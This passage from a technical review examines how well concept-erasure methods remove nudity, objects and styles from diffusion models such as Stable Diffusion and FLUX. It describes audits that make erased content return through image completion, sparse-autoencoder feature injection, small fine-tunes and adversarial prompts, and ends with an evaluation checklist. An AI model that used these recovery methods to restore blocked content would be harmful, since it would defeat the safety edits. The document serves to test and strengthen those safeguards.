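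Some of the increase in the noise test's CLIP score comes from having more attempts, because the researchers ran the test several times and kept the image with the highest score for the target.

Deng and colleagues used a similar test, in which the edited model continues from a partly denoised image of the target. They found that models edited with methods designed to resist adversarial prompts still reconstructed the concept. Part of the reason is that such methods change little of the network. The cross-attention key and value matrices they edit hold 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL.

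Their own eraser, AVCE, also shrinks the key and value matrices of the self-attention layers, which receive no text. For a layer with weights W, it computes

W′ = W(I + κΣ)⁻¹

where Σ collects the directions of image features that appear where the concept is drawn, and κ here is the strength of the edit. A direction with an eigenvalue of 1 in Σ keeps a third of its strength at κ = 2, and directions outside Σ don't change. Deng and colleagues report that AVCE improves on the audit scores of the strongest earlier method by a factor of 3.84. However, AVCE uses auditing signals during training, so its success on the same kind of audit is weaker evidence than success on an independent test would be.

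### A sparse-autoencoder audit

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervene directly in the edited model's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Their audit, SAE-Audit, has four main steps.

1. Run the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as "cat" and "dog".
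2. Train autoencoders on the original model's activations at three places in the U-Net.
3. At each place, choose the ten features that responded most specifically to the target in the original model and responded least after the edit.
4. Add the original model's response on these 30 features to the edited model's activations at every denoising step, and check whether the target returns in new scenes.

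The audit covers ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, SPEED, MACE and SDErasure on 13 concepts. In 67 of the 78 combinations of method and concept, the method had erased the target well enough to test, and the target returned in 40 of those. It returned in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for styles, characters and logos. Adding the same amounts to random features, as a control, had almost no effect.

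The figure of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues chose the three places in the network by two different rules and counted a combination if either rule worked. Individually, the rules succeeded 22 and 37 times. They had also seen results on the test scenes before settling some details. In a new test on cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features. This result fell short of their original criterion. Human raters accepted 10 of 20 such images and 1 of 20 controls. Other images had cat fur but no cat, and a detector can wrongly count these as successes.

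A recovery is also hard to interpret, because the added direction comes from the original model and can produce the target even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The edited model may therefore draw a cat because the audit supplied the information, and Shi and colleagues leave open how much the model itself retained. The audit does show that the rest of the network can still turn that information into a picture.

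### Which spectral edits these tests cover

None of these studies tested an edit of the weights' own singular values, whether trained spectral shifts, Spectral Nullification or TASN. Among related methods, all of the studies tested UCE, and the composition and entanglement studies also tested RECE and SAFREE. Shi and colleagues also tested SPEED's null-space edit. They could audit four SPEED models edited to remove objects or nudity, and the target returned in all four. None of the studies tested CURE, ICE or CASE.

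Spectral Nullification edits OV matrices and leaves the same parts of the network unchanged as UCE does, so it would probably count as avoidance. A singular-value eraser that also trained the convolution and self-attention layers might do better.

### FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and few-step models

Ziv and Sharif provide the most detailed results for newer models. Because FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no separate cross-attention layers, they applied UCE's edit to the layers that first process the text embeddings. They also tested few-step models, which usually start as copies of a slower "teacher" model and are trained to generate similar images in four steps or fewer. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo is the few-step version of 3.5 Large, and they trained FLUX SCFM themselves from FLUX Dev.

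The table shows the percentage of images that NudeNet flagged on 1,000 explicit prompts. EraseAnything is a LoRA-based eraser designed for newer models.

| Edit | 3.5 Large | 3.5 Turbo (few-step) | FLUX Dev | FLUX SCFM (few-step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| ESD | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| EraseAnything | 14.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 27.8 |

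UCE removed only 24% of the nudity from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 18% from FLUX Dev. Singular-value edits may also remove little from these models, because they would probably have to act on the same text layers that UCE edits or on attention layers that process text and image together.

The few-step models produced more nudity than the many-step models after every edit, partly because they also produced more before any edit. ESD removed 74% of the nudity from FLUX SCFM and 78% from FLUX Dev. The difference in removal was larger for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where EraseAnything removed 39% from Large but only 7% from Turbo.

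Ziv and Sharif tested whether training for speed conflicts with training for erasure, and found that the two change the weights in almost unrelated directions. A better explanation is that some few-step models are more sensitive to weight changes. Small changes altered Turbo's predictions about twice as much as Large's, while SCFM was about as stable as its teacher. A singular-value edit that is harmless in a 50-step model could therefore do more damage in Turbo. DICE, Ziv and Sharif's eraser for few-step models, reduced flagged images on FLUX Schnell to 4.6%, compared with at least 16.1% for the earlier methods.

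The number of steps affects ordinary models too. With EraseAnything on FLUX Dev, NudeNet flagged 8.2% of images at 50 steps and 10.0% at 16. A schedule such as TASN's would also be harder to apply in a four-step model, because it would have only four strengths to set.

There is less evidence on side effects in these models. Wang and colleagues found that ESD on FLUX reduced success on related concepts to 36–41%, while success on unrelated concepts stayed above 95%. *TEA* (2026), which changes the text encoder, shows example images from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

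### A minimum test for a singular-value eraser

A convincing evaluation of a singular-value eraser would include at least the following tests.

1. Run every test on the unedited model too, and on a copy with the same number of randomly chosen components changed. Without the first, a failure to draw celebrities from descriptions looks like erasure. The second shows whether the choice of components matters, as random features did for Shi and colleagues.
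2. Use two detectors with thresholds fixed in advance, generate several images per prompt, and have people check a sample. Two detectors disagreed on whether ESD had removed 78% or 47% of the nudity in FLUX Dev, and detectors can mistake fur for a cat.
3. Prompt for the target by name, by description and by its usual setting. MACE's failures on objects rose from 1.4% with names to 29.5% with long descriptions.
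4. Run at least one fixed adversarial set and one attack that adapts to the edited model, and rerun an established eraser with the same code. MACE's score on Ring-A-Bell ranged from 5% to around 90% between papers.
5. Measure related and unrelated concepts separately. In EMMA, random objects hid most of the damage that MACE did to similar ones.
6. Add prompts with several objects, colours and positions to the FID and CLIP score. AdvUnlearn's FID was close to normal while its composition score fell by more than a third.
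7. Repeat the tests at several strengths, for example by changing α or the number of components, and report removal and damage together. Most erasers can trade one for the other, so a single setting doesn't show which method is better.
8. Let the edited model complete pictures that the original model began, with unrelated concepts as a control. UCE's targets appeared in 4.4% of images from ordinary prompts but in 62.1% of completed pictures.
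9. If the weights will be public, fine-tune the edited model on unrelated images and test it again. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that golf balls returned to a model edited with ESD-u after fine-tuning on only 50 images. They also found golf balls in 80% of UCE's images before any fine-tuning, so the first check has to be that the erasure worked at all.
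10. Test each model and number of denoising steps that users will get. EraseAnything removed more than a third of the nudity from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large but hardly any from its few-step version.
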